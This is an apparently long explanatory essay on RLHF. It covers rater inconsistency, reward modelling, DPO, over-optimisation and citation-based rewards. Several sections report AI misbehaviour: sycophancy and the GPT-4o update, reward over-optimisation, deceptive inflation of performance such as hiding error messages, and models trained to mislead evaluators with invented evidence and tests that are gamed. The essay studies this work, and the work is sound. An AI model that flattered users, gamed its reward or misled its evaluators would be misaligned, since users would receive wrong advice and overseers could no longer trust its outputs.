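Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of the checks to two existing datasets in which people give scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, the same rater's scores for two near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, 17% of scores for requests with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

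These results are for scores, so they probably overstate the problem for comparisons. Someone whose idea of a 60 changes from day to day might still always prefer the same one of two answers. The authors also accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency does not average out over many raters, because it shifts scores in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the consistent ones are right, since a person who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

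The paper also answers the objection that raters weren't paying attention, reporting that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. To limit the cost of repeated questions, it suggests repeating only a small sample. It does not establish whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model, which is what a company would most want to know before paying for the checks.

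### How the question and the training shift the choice

In most studies, researchers don't know what raters really want, so it is hard to tell whether a new question changed what raters want or only how they expressed it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem by teaching participants what to want in a delivery game, where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short stretches of play.

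Raters can compare stretches of behaviour in at least two sensible ways. They can add up the points within each stretch, which favours a vehicle that has just collected some coins. Or they can judge how far the moves fell short of the best available, which favours a vehicle heading straight for the destination even if it hasn't arrived. An algorithm that assumes one method will misinterpret comparisons from raters who use the other.

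The researchers tried to move people towards each method in turn. Showing the relevant number beside each stretch shifted choices significantly towards the matching method, with about 40 people per condition. Teaching people the method beforehand also worked, with ten people per condition. When trained participants moved to a different game, the simpler method, adding up points, carried over, but the more demanding one did not. The researchers suspect that learning both that method and a second game had tired participants.

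The smallest change was to reword only the question, which was tested with nine people per condition. Some people saw a question about immediate outcomes and others a question about good decision-making, instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Both questions moved choices in the intended direction, but only the outcomes question had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question designed to favour a third method significantly moved people towards the decision-making method instead.

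Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see these effects as an opportunity, since a team can bring raters closer to what its algorithm assumes. The interventions usually produced better learned rewards, although training people to add up points made the result worse. The effects are also a warning, because raters might well pick different winners when asked "Which answer is more help to the borrower today?" and "Which answer shows better financial judgement?", and a record of only the winner doesn't show which question they answered. The experiments used paths in a game, so the size of the effect for language-model answers is unknown. The researchers also cite evidence that people who know they are training a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm.

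### Slower ways of asking

If people form many of their preferences while answering, it may be better to help them form those preferences well. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) cites earlier findings that prompting doctors to reflect can make their diagnoses more accurate, and that consumers report their preferences more accurately after reflecting on them.

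*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) builds such prompting into a conversation with a language model. A participant watches a few contrasting examples of behaviour and says what is right or wrong with each. The model guesses which features the person is using, suggests others, and asks whether these matter. The person can then revise their view. Next, the system shows the example it is least sure about and asks for a verdict with reasons. A language model then uses the whole conversation as instructions for judging new cases on that person's behalf.

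In the first study, 21 people judged whether a character gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The researchers tested how well their system predicted each participant's verdicts on other cases, and compared it with a system that collected examples with explanations but held no reflective conversation. Their system's accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for the other, in the first study (averaged so that common and rare verdicts count equally) and 65%, compared with 53%, in the second, where the evidence was weaker.

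In the orchard study, the conversation took about 16 minutes and yielded four explained examples, whereas participants labelled 50 cases in under 14 minutes, about 16 seconds each. Quick labels were a better use of time where people largely agreed. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 labels from each of the nine people reached 77% accuracy, well above the reflective system. In the orchard study, where ideas of respect varied widely, pooling everyone's labels gave results no better than chance.

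Blair and colleagues interviewed the participants, and several said that the examples and suggestions had changed their idea of respect. That change might have come from their own reflection or from the model's influence. Participants also labelled the test cases after the conversation, so part of the improvement may have come from the conversation shaping the labels it was supposed to predict. Nobody later asked them whether they stood by the resulting judgements.

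Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people for the values behind a choice instead of the choice. They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three hard questions, such as what a chatbot should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot then interviewed them. If someone began with a slogan, it asked what they had paid attention to when they faced a similar choice, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It summarized the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card might describe helping a person find older, wiser people to talk to.

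Participants then read short stories, written by a language model, in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second. This produced a network of 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. In the abortion case, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top, although nobody had labelled her an expert.

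This study did ask for people's approval. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final network was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. But they were endorsing the cards and the procedure, not a model's answers, because Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on such a network to future work. The stories are another weakness, because the researchers told the language model to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that the model could introduce bias.

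### Signs of haste

A team that can't afford interviews can still look for signs of haste in the comparisons it has. The crudest sign is a choice made too quickly. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word contract takes 20 minutes to read, so someone who chooses after 90 seconds can't have read all of it. Another sign is that a superficial feature of the answers predicts the choices. Lambert lists length, formatting and the opening words of an answer among the known biases. A team can test for these biases by including pairs in which the longer or better-formatted answer is clearly worse.

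Reversals are harder to interpret because a careful rater may also reverse a choice when two answers are about equally good. They suggest carelessness mainly when quick choices reverse more often than slow ones on similar pairs. Reasons that would fit any answer ("clear and informative") are also a bad sign, though given Wu's experiment, specific reasons are not very reassuring either.

A rater who always picks the friendlier answer can pass most of these tests. To detect this habit, the team has to have people judge a sample of the pairs again, with the documents and enough time. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters pick answer A on the loan after two minutes, and that 85 of those 90 switch to B once they have read clause 9. The original 90% agreement would then have come mostly from raters not having read the contract.

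## Training a model on the comparisons

Developers fit a statistical model to data on which answer won each comparison, so that they can score answers no rater has seen. They almost always use the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a hidden strength, a positive number p. It assumes that an answer's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength:

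P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Developers usually write the strength as exp(r), where r is the reward and can be any number, positive or negative. The formula then becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. A high reward therefore means only that people would probably prefer the answer to ones with lower rewards, not that the answer is good.

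Suppose that in the loan example only 60 of 100 raters, instead of the earlier 90, prefer answer A, which wrongly advises early repayment. The strengths of A and B are then in the ratio 60 to 40, and their rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The difference would be the same whether every rater was torn or 60 were sure of A and 40 were sure of B, because the model treats all disagreement as noise around a single strength per answer.

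Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers usually build the reward model. They take a language model, often one that has already learned from example answers, and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a question and answer into one number. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the raters' choices. For one comparison:

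loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

If the reward model scores A and B equally, the loss is 0.693 on every comparison. If it scores A higher by 0.405, the loss is 0.511 on the 60% of comparisons that A wins and 0.916 on the 40% that B wins. The average is 0.673, the lowest possible for a 60–40 split. A difference of 2 would raise the average to 0.927, because the model would be too confident in A on the comparisons that B wins.

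Most pairs, however, get only one judgement, and the loss on that judgement keeps falling as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's. The reward model therefore needs many similar pairs to learn that raters are split. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because repeated passes encourage the model to memorise them.

### The training objective

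If the reward model's score were all that counted in reinforcement learning, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The policy is trained to maximise:

average reward − β × KL

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answers the policy writes. The penalty weight, β, sets how heavily training penalizes this distance, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it started.

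The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula. Lambert derives it by dividing the objective by β and rearranging it into a single KL divergence between the policy and another probability distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy must be that other distribution:

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

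Here y is an answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to the question add up to 1.

### How 60% becomes 98%

If A and B are the only two answers, Z cancels:

new odds of A = starting odds of A × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1. Dividing the reward difference of 0.405 by β gives 4.05, and exp(4.05) is about 58. The trained model therefore gives A about 58 times as often as B, or 98% of the time.

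This training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, their odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1. The model reproduces the raters' split only when β = 1.

| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

The penalty is too small to prevent this. Going from even odds to always giving A raises the average reward by 0.20, while the penalty is only 0.1 × ln 2, about 0.07. Even if training started from a reference model that gave the correct answer, B, nine times out of ten, the trained model would still give A 86.5% of the time.

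Random errors do much less damage. Suppose everyone who reads the contract would choose B, but a fifth of the raters toss a coin instead of reading it. B still wins 90% of comparisons, and the trained model gives B almost every time. Coin tosses can shrink B's majority but can't reverse it, whereas a shared liking for pleasant prose can make A win more than half the comparisons, and training then amplifies the error.

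This can cause trouble even when no rater is wrong. If raters disagree about a question of value, with 60% thinking the borrower should lend to the brother and 40% thinking he shouldn't, the same calculation produces a model that recommends lending 98% of the time.

The objective pushes the model towards 98%, but that figure is not a forecast for any particular chatbot. In real training, the policy chooses among a vast number of possible answers, developers often stop before it reaches the optimum, and the reward model may have learned from other contracts that fees matter.

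### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning requires the developer to run several models together and to generate fresh answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a shortcut in *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually called DPO. They turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

r(y) = β × log(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + β × log Z

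The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels out of the difference. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a formula that contains only the policy, the reference model and the raters' choices, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the two in the wrong order.

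DPO also has the loan problem. A 60–40 split corresponds to a reward difference of 0.405, so with β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the best policy gives A 98% of the time.

Lambert points out that DPO can lower the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected one falls further, and it isn't clear where the lost probability goes. Ordinary DPO also trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, so the data may never include the mistakes that the policy starts making during training. Several comparisons have found DPO slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Developers still use it widely because it is simple and lets them quickly try out new data.

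### From 2017 to 2026

Christiano and colleagues used the same basic formula in 2017 to turn comparisons of video clips into a reward. They allowed for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random, and kept updating the reward model while the simulated robot was learning.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

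Ouyang and colleagues extended this method to general instructions in 2022. They trained a model on example answers, then trained a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. This three-stage process became standard, and OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

Human comparisons play a smaller part in training in 2026 than they once did. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process in which supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions, RLHF and related methods mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and verifiable rewards build skills such as mathematics. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1 largely on problems with checkable answers, then added preference-based reward models in a final stage that combined both kinds of reward.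 Some developers now train separate specialist models and combine their skills in one model. Kimi K3 drew on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten.

Models have also taken over much of the judging. When their judgments supply the reward for reinforcement learning, the approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Most popular public datasets for DPO and similar methods contain a strong model's judgments. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used an even cheaper method, taking the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion. This may teach a model to write more like the larger one, but no person has judged the larger model's advice to be right.

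AI judges can share errors too. GPT-4, for instance, tended to favour long answers and answers that resembled its own. The leading companies don't publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't say how many human judgements were used to train the current versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

### Over-optimisation

The 98% calculation assumed that the reward model had reproduced the raters' preferences perfectly. But the reward model makes mistakes, and the policy can raise its score by exploiting them. Over-optimisation occurs when further training keeps raising the score while the answers get worse. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that as they let the policy move further from the reference model, people at first liked its summaries more but eventually liked them less, even though the predicted preference was still rising.

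Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices, then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

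The true score, meaning the large model's, rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the score followed these curves closely:

- picking the best of many answers: true score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the improvement is gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early.

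The curves describe errors a small model makes in copying a large one, so they leave out the raters' own errors. If most raters miss the fee in clause 9, a model that copies their preferences perfectly will repeat the mistake, and a curve measured against those preferences will show no decline.

Later research found the same problem in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) saw answers deteriorate under DPO and two related methods, sometimes before training had gone through the data once. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models. This reduced the exploitation of errors but didn't eliminate it, because the reward models shared some errors.

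### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

A liking for sycophantic answers is a good candidate for a shared error. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label features of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public comparisons and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. It gave an answer a modest advantage but, as in the loan calculation, that can be enough.

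In tests on questions where the user held a common misconception, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a flattering answer that endorsed the misconception above a short truthful correction 95% of the time. A truthful answer that also explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also sometimes preferred the flattering answer, but less often than the reward model did. The raters' preferences can't explain all sycophancy, because some of the models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

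More recent models are less sycophantic on some tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its own tests, which used prompts designed to provoke them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that eleven leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering replies as higher in quality, so even people who are trying to judge quality may reward sycophancy highly.

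The best-known failure in a public product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

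OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

A thumbs-up usually records how a user feels at the end of a conversation. The borrower who hears "yes, repay" may click it and discover the $900 charge a month later, which is one argument for hindsight judgements. OpenAI's account fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the buttons, because the company changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of any one change alone.

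### Raters who cannot see everything

A careful, honest rater who never sees clause 9 can still reward the wrong advice. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assumed that raters see only part of what an AI system does and judge it by what they believe happened, while the developer trains the system as if the raters had seen everything.

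They proved that if training produces a policy that raters judge best but that isn't actually best, it must differ from the best policy in at least one of two ways. In "deceptive inflation", the policy makes raters overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, for example by hiding the error messages from a failed software installation. In "overjustification", it works to correct raters who would otherwise underestimate it, even when the correction isn't worth the effort. A loan adviser might leave the fee out of its summary, or it might give the borrower far too many calculations to show that it had been thorough.

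A developer who knows exactly what the raters can see can sometimes correct for their limited view. In other cases, several sets of goals explain the raters' choices equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind won't settle which is right. These are theorems about idealised raters, so they don't show how often chatbots behave this way.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF would make a model better at defending wrong answers without anyone intending it. The study used human participants and tasks with known correct answers.

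In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test in a large set.

Wen and colleagues trained two reward models for the questions, one on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot comparisons. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests.

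They then hired 35 people with reading experience to judge the answers, giving them the passage and three minutes per answer. They also hired ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
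|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. In the first case, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The evaluators were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

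The trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked out misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs also became harder to read. In one case, a trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, although it failed the evaluator's first test.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models became more accurate, and evaluators accepted their wrong outputs far less often than wrong outputs from models trained with the flawed rewards. The flawed rewards therefore seem to have caused much of the effect. It remained unclear whether the flaws were typical of RLHF.

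In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original paper's code. They found that the reward models in the question task were given the question, the two options and the argument, but never the passage, so they could assess whether the argument sounded good but not whether the answer was right. The policy was given only the beginning of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed for a correct answer.

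They first reran the training with general comparisons, using much the same setup as Wen and colleagues, and reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models had also learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

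This shows that access to the passage matters a great deal, but the lack of access doesn't fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues removed the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove that pattern. Their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for it is therefore stronger than their evidence.

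Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters often can't check long documents. This is true of many raters, but the paper's main text presented the setup as standard and didn't discuss the missing passages. Also, a company training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let the model read them.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so their critique doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the particular models Wen and colleagues had trained. The programming result also still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker. The policy saw only part of the problem in about a third of cases and had to keep its programs short, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody in the dispute has rerun the experiment with these flaws fixed. Its reward also came from a program that imitated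 hurried raters, not a model trained on their comparisons.

The claim that standard RLHF produces an effect of this size has lost its support. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. For paid raters, the experiments support the narrower conclusion that if the reward model has no access to the contract, training can reward advice for sounding right, and people who do have the contract may still believe it.

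## Training a model to cite evidence and checking the citations

If a reward model can't read a source document, such as a contract, the answer can quote the relevant part. GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2022, supported its answers with quotations from web pages or from a document the user had supplied. The rater, the reward model and the user could all check the answer against the same few lines.

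### How GopherCite worked

GopherCite was a fine-tuned version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. When someone asked a question, the system sent it unchanged to Google Search and fetched the top results. The model then cycled through the pages, writing up to 64 candidate answers that each drew on a single page. A reward model scored the candidates, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

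Each candidate contained the claim, the title of the page and the quotation, in that order. While the model was writing the quotation, the software allowed only text that matched the page exactly. Without this restriction, the model's quotations were perfect about 75% of the time after brief fine-tuning. The restriction prevented misquotations in the remaining cases, so users could be sure that the quoted words were on the page.

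No suitable training examples existed, so Menick and colleagues showed the original Gopher a few samples of the format and had it write tens of thousands of answers. Contractors picked out the good ones, which left about 5,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then compared pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model. Before choosing the better one, they answered two questions about each:

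- Is the answer plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation?
- Does the quotation support the whole answer, with no other information?

An answer can pass one of the two tests, plausibility and support, and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, because it doesn't explain why the seeds are there. When asked for the date of a rugby match in a poem, GopherCite gave a precise date, which was plausible but not supported, because the lines it quoted from the poem contain no date.

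Menick and colleagues kept only raters whose preferences matched the researchers' on 85% of test items. In Coyne's terms, the raters' job was to extend the researchers' judgement to more cases, not to contribute their own views.

The reward model learned from about 33,000 rated pairs to predict which answer raters would prefer and whether they would call an answer both plausible and supported. Like the raters, it received the quotation but not the rest of the page, because the researchers wanted its predictions to rely on what people would see. As a result, neither the raters nor the reward model could take into account anything important that the quotation left out.

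The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to score well, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. They went through the cycle of collecting ratings and retraining six times, four times on questions with short answers and twice on questions that need an explanation.

GopherCite also used the reward model to decide when to abstain, replying "I don't know" if even the best candidate answer scored below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold made it answer fewer questions but do better on those it answered.

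### What the raters found

Paid raters assessed the answers to 115 questions that people had typed into Google and 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table shows the share of answers that the raters judged both plausible and supported.

| Version of GopherCite | Google questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
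| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of many | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The last row uses 64 candidates for the Google questions and 16 for the Reddit ones. The margins of error are six to eight points either way, so the order of the bottom two rows on the Google questions may be due to chance. Choosing the best of many candidates clearly helped more than reinforcement learning. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the candidates more alike, so choosing among them helped less.

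For comparison, reference answers that people had paired with Wikipedia paragraphs scored 83.5% on the Google questions. When the researchers kept the correct answers but replaced each paragraph with a random sentence from the same article, the score fell to 3.5%. The raters were evidently reading the evidence and not just approving answers they knew to be right.

When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions on which the reward model scored its answers lowest, raters judged over 90% of its remaining answers to the Google questions plausible and supported, and over 80% of those to the Reddit questions. The Google figure is higher than the one for the human reference answers, but the people who wrote those could not skip the hard questions. The result shows that the reward model's scores predicted fairly well which answers raters would reject.

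People were less impressed when they compared whole answers. On the Google questions, they preferred GopherCite's answers to the reference answers about half the time, but they preferred them to the top-rated Reddit answers only 43% of the time. Presentation was part of the reason, because the Reddit answers were longer and the raters often chose based on structure.

### Answers that are supported but false

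Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. Raters who saw the quotations called 59% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, comparing them with a list of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22% both truthful and informative.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it said firemen burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew these answers weren't literally true, but the instructions hadn't prepared them for slogans and fiction.

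Better instructions would presumably fix some of this. A harder problem is that almost nobody writes a web page to say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. A model that has to support its answer with a quotation can therefore find far more text to quote for the false answer than for the true one. The model did well on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because articles debunking it are easy to find.

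In the loan example, an answer can mislead even if its source is completely reliable. Suppose clause 4 of the contract says the borrower "may repay at any time". A model answers "Yes, you can repay early without any trouble" and quotes clause 4 exactly. A rater with two minutes may well mark the answer as supported, since the quotation permits repayment and mentions no charge. But the $900 fee is in clause 9, which the answer doesn't quote. The borrower, who wanted to know whether repaying early was a good idea, does so and loses $300.

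Four questions about a citation are easy to run together here, and they need different checks.

| Question | How to check | The answer that quotes clause 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Software can look for the words in the document. | Yes, the words are in the contract. |
| Does it support the claim? | Someone reads the passage next to the claim. | It supports "you can repay early", but not "without any trouble". |
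| Is the claim true? | Someone looks for evidence elsewhere, including evidence against it. | No, because clause 9 sets a fee. |
| Did the source shape the answer? | Someone changes the source and sees whether the answer changes. | Unknown. The model may say yes to everyone who asks. |

GopherCite's software settled the first question, and its raters dealt with the second. Nobody could answer the third from the quotation alone. The training did nothing to settle the fourth, and there is some reason for doubt because the model wrote its claim before choosing a quotation to go with it, although it had the page in its context throughout.

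A developer could test this by giving the model a copy of the contract in which the fee in clause 9 is $100 instead of $900. Early repayment would then save the borrower $500, so the model should change its advice if it had used the clause rather than merely learned to warn against early repayment.

Some true claims also can't be supported by a single quotation. The correct advice on the loan needs the fee from clause 9, the interest saving from a payment schedule and a subtraction, but GopherCite could quote only one passage. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher. Supporting that claim would take a list of every president's occupations. They suggest that in a debate, the claim would stand if the opponent failed to find a counterexample.

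### WebGPT and Sparrow

OpenAI's WebGPT, from 2021, learned to write its own search queries and could search again after seeing the results, whereas GopherCite searched with the user's question unchanged. WebGPT learned first from human demonstrations of the task, then from comparisons. It collected several short quotations and wrote an answer that linked its claims to them. Raters judged the answer as a whole, which makes it harder to say how often an individual claim had support, as Menick and colleagues set out to measure.

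DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow extended the use of quoted evidence to conversation. It could search the web and show evidence with a reply, and raters considered that evidence when comparing replies. Raters also checked Sparrow against 23 rules, one at a time, including a rule against pretending to be human. For each check, a person tried to get Sparrow to break one rule, and raters then judged whether it had. This showed the designers which rule Sparrow had broken and let them train a separate model to predict violations.

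On factual questions, Sparrow gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78% of the time, and it broke its rules in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. The two figures measure different things, because a quotation can help a rater check a fact but doesn't help them judge whether the chatbot is posing as a doctor.

Newer systems have replaced all three. They search far more widely and write far longer answers, and other language models do most of the checking.

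### Rewarding quotation without raters

Software can easily measure exact copying, so a developer could reward copying from trusted texts without using raters. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) did this with Quote-Tuning in *Verifiable by Design*. Their score is the percentage of an answer's overlapping 25-character strings that appear in Wikipedia. The model answers from memory, without a search engine, which can work because its pre-training data almost certainly included Wikipedia.

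For each of up to 20,000 questions, they had a model write several answers. They paired an answer that quoted more with one that quoted less, kept the lengths similar so that the model would not learn to write longer answers instead, and trained on the pairs with DPO. For a version of Meta's Llama 2, the average score on questions from the same source rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. On the Reddit questions, which it had not trained on, the score rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. The answers stayed about as close to the reference answers as before.

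In one example, the models were asked who had won the most awards as most valuable player in American professional basketball. The original model said LeBron James, with four championships, "followed closely" by a player with five awards. The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, and copied much of its wording from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues also report better results on TruthfulQA, where GopherCite had done badly. Wikipedia probably contains fewer slogans presented as facts than the open web does.

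But the score rewards text for appearing in Wikipedia, even if it doesn't answer the question or support the sentence around it. If the trusted text were the loan contract, copying clause 4 would score as high as copying clause 9.

### Rewards for long research reports

Most work on citation rewards in 2025 and 2026 has been about deep research agents, which are language models that search many times, read what they find and write a report with citations. On one set of science questions, reports from OpenAI's Deep Research contained about 80 citations each. Human raters could not check that many citations in every report a model writes during training, so developers have a second language model check them.

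Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) released the best-documented example, DR Tulu, along with its data and code. The model has 8 billion weights. They first trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples of research, most of them written by GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers.

Most of DR Tulu's reward came from rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Each rubric was specific to one question, unlike Sparrow's rules, which applied to every conversation. A language model wrote the rubrics after searching for relevant documents, and added new ones during training by comparing DR Tulu's current answers.

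A separate citation reward works claim by claim. A judge model gives each claim two marks:

- r measures support. It is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. A claim with no citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
- p measures relevance. It is 1 if the cited passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets 1.

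The two marks combine into a score for the claim, which is zero if either mark is zero:

claim score = 2 × r × p / (r + p)

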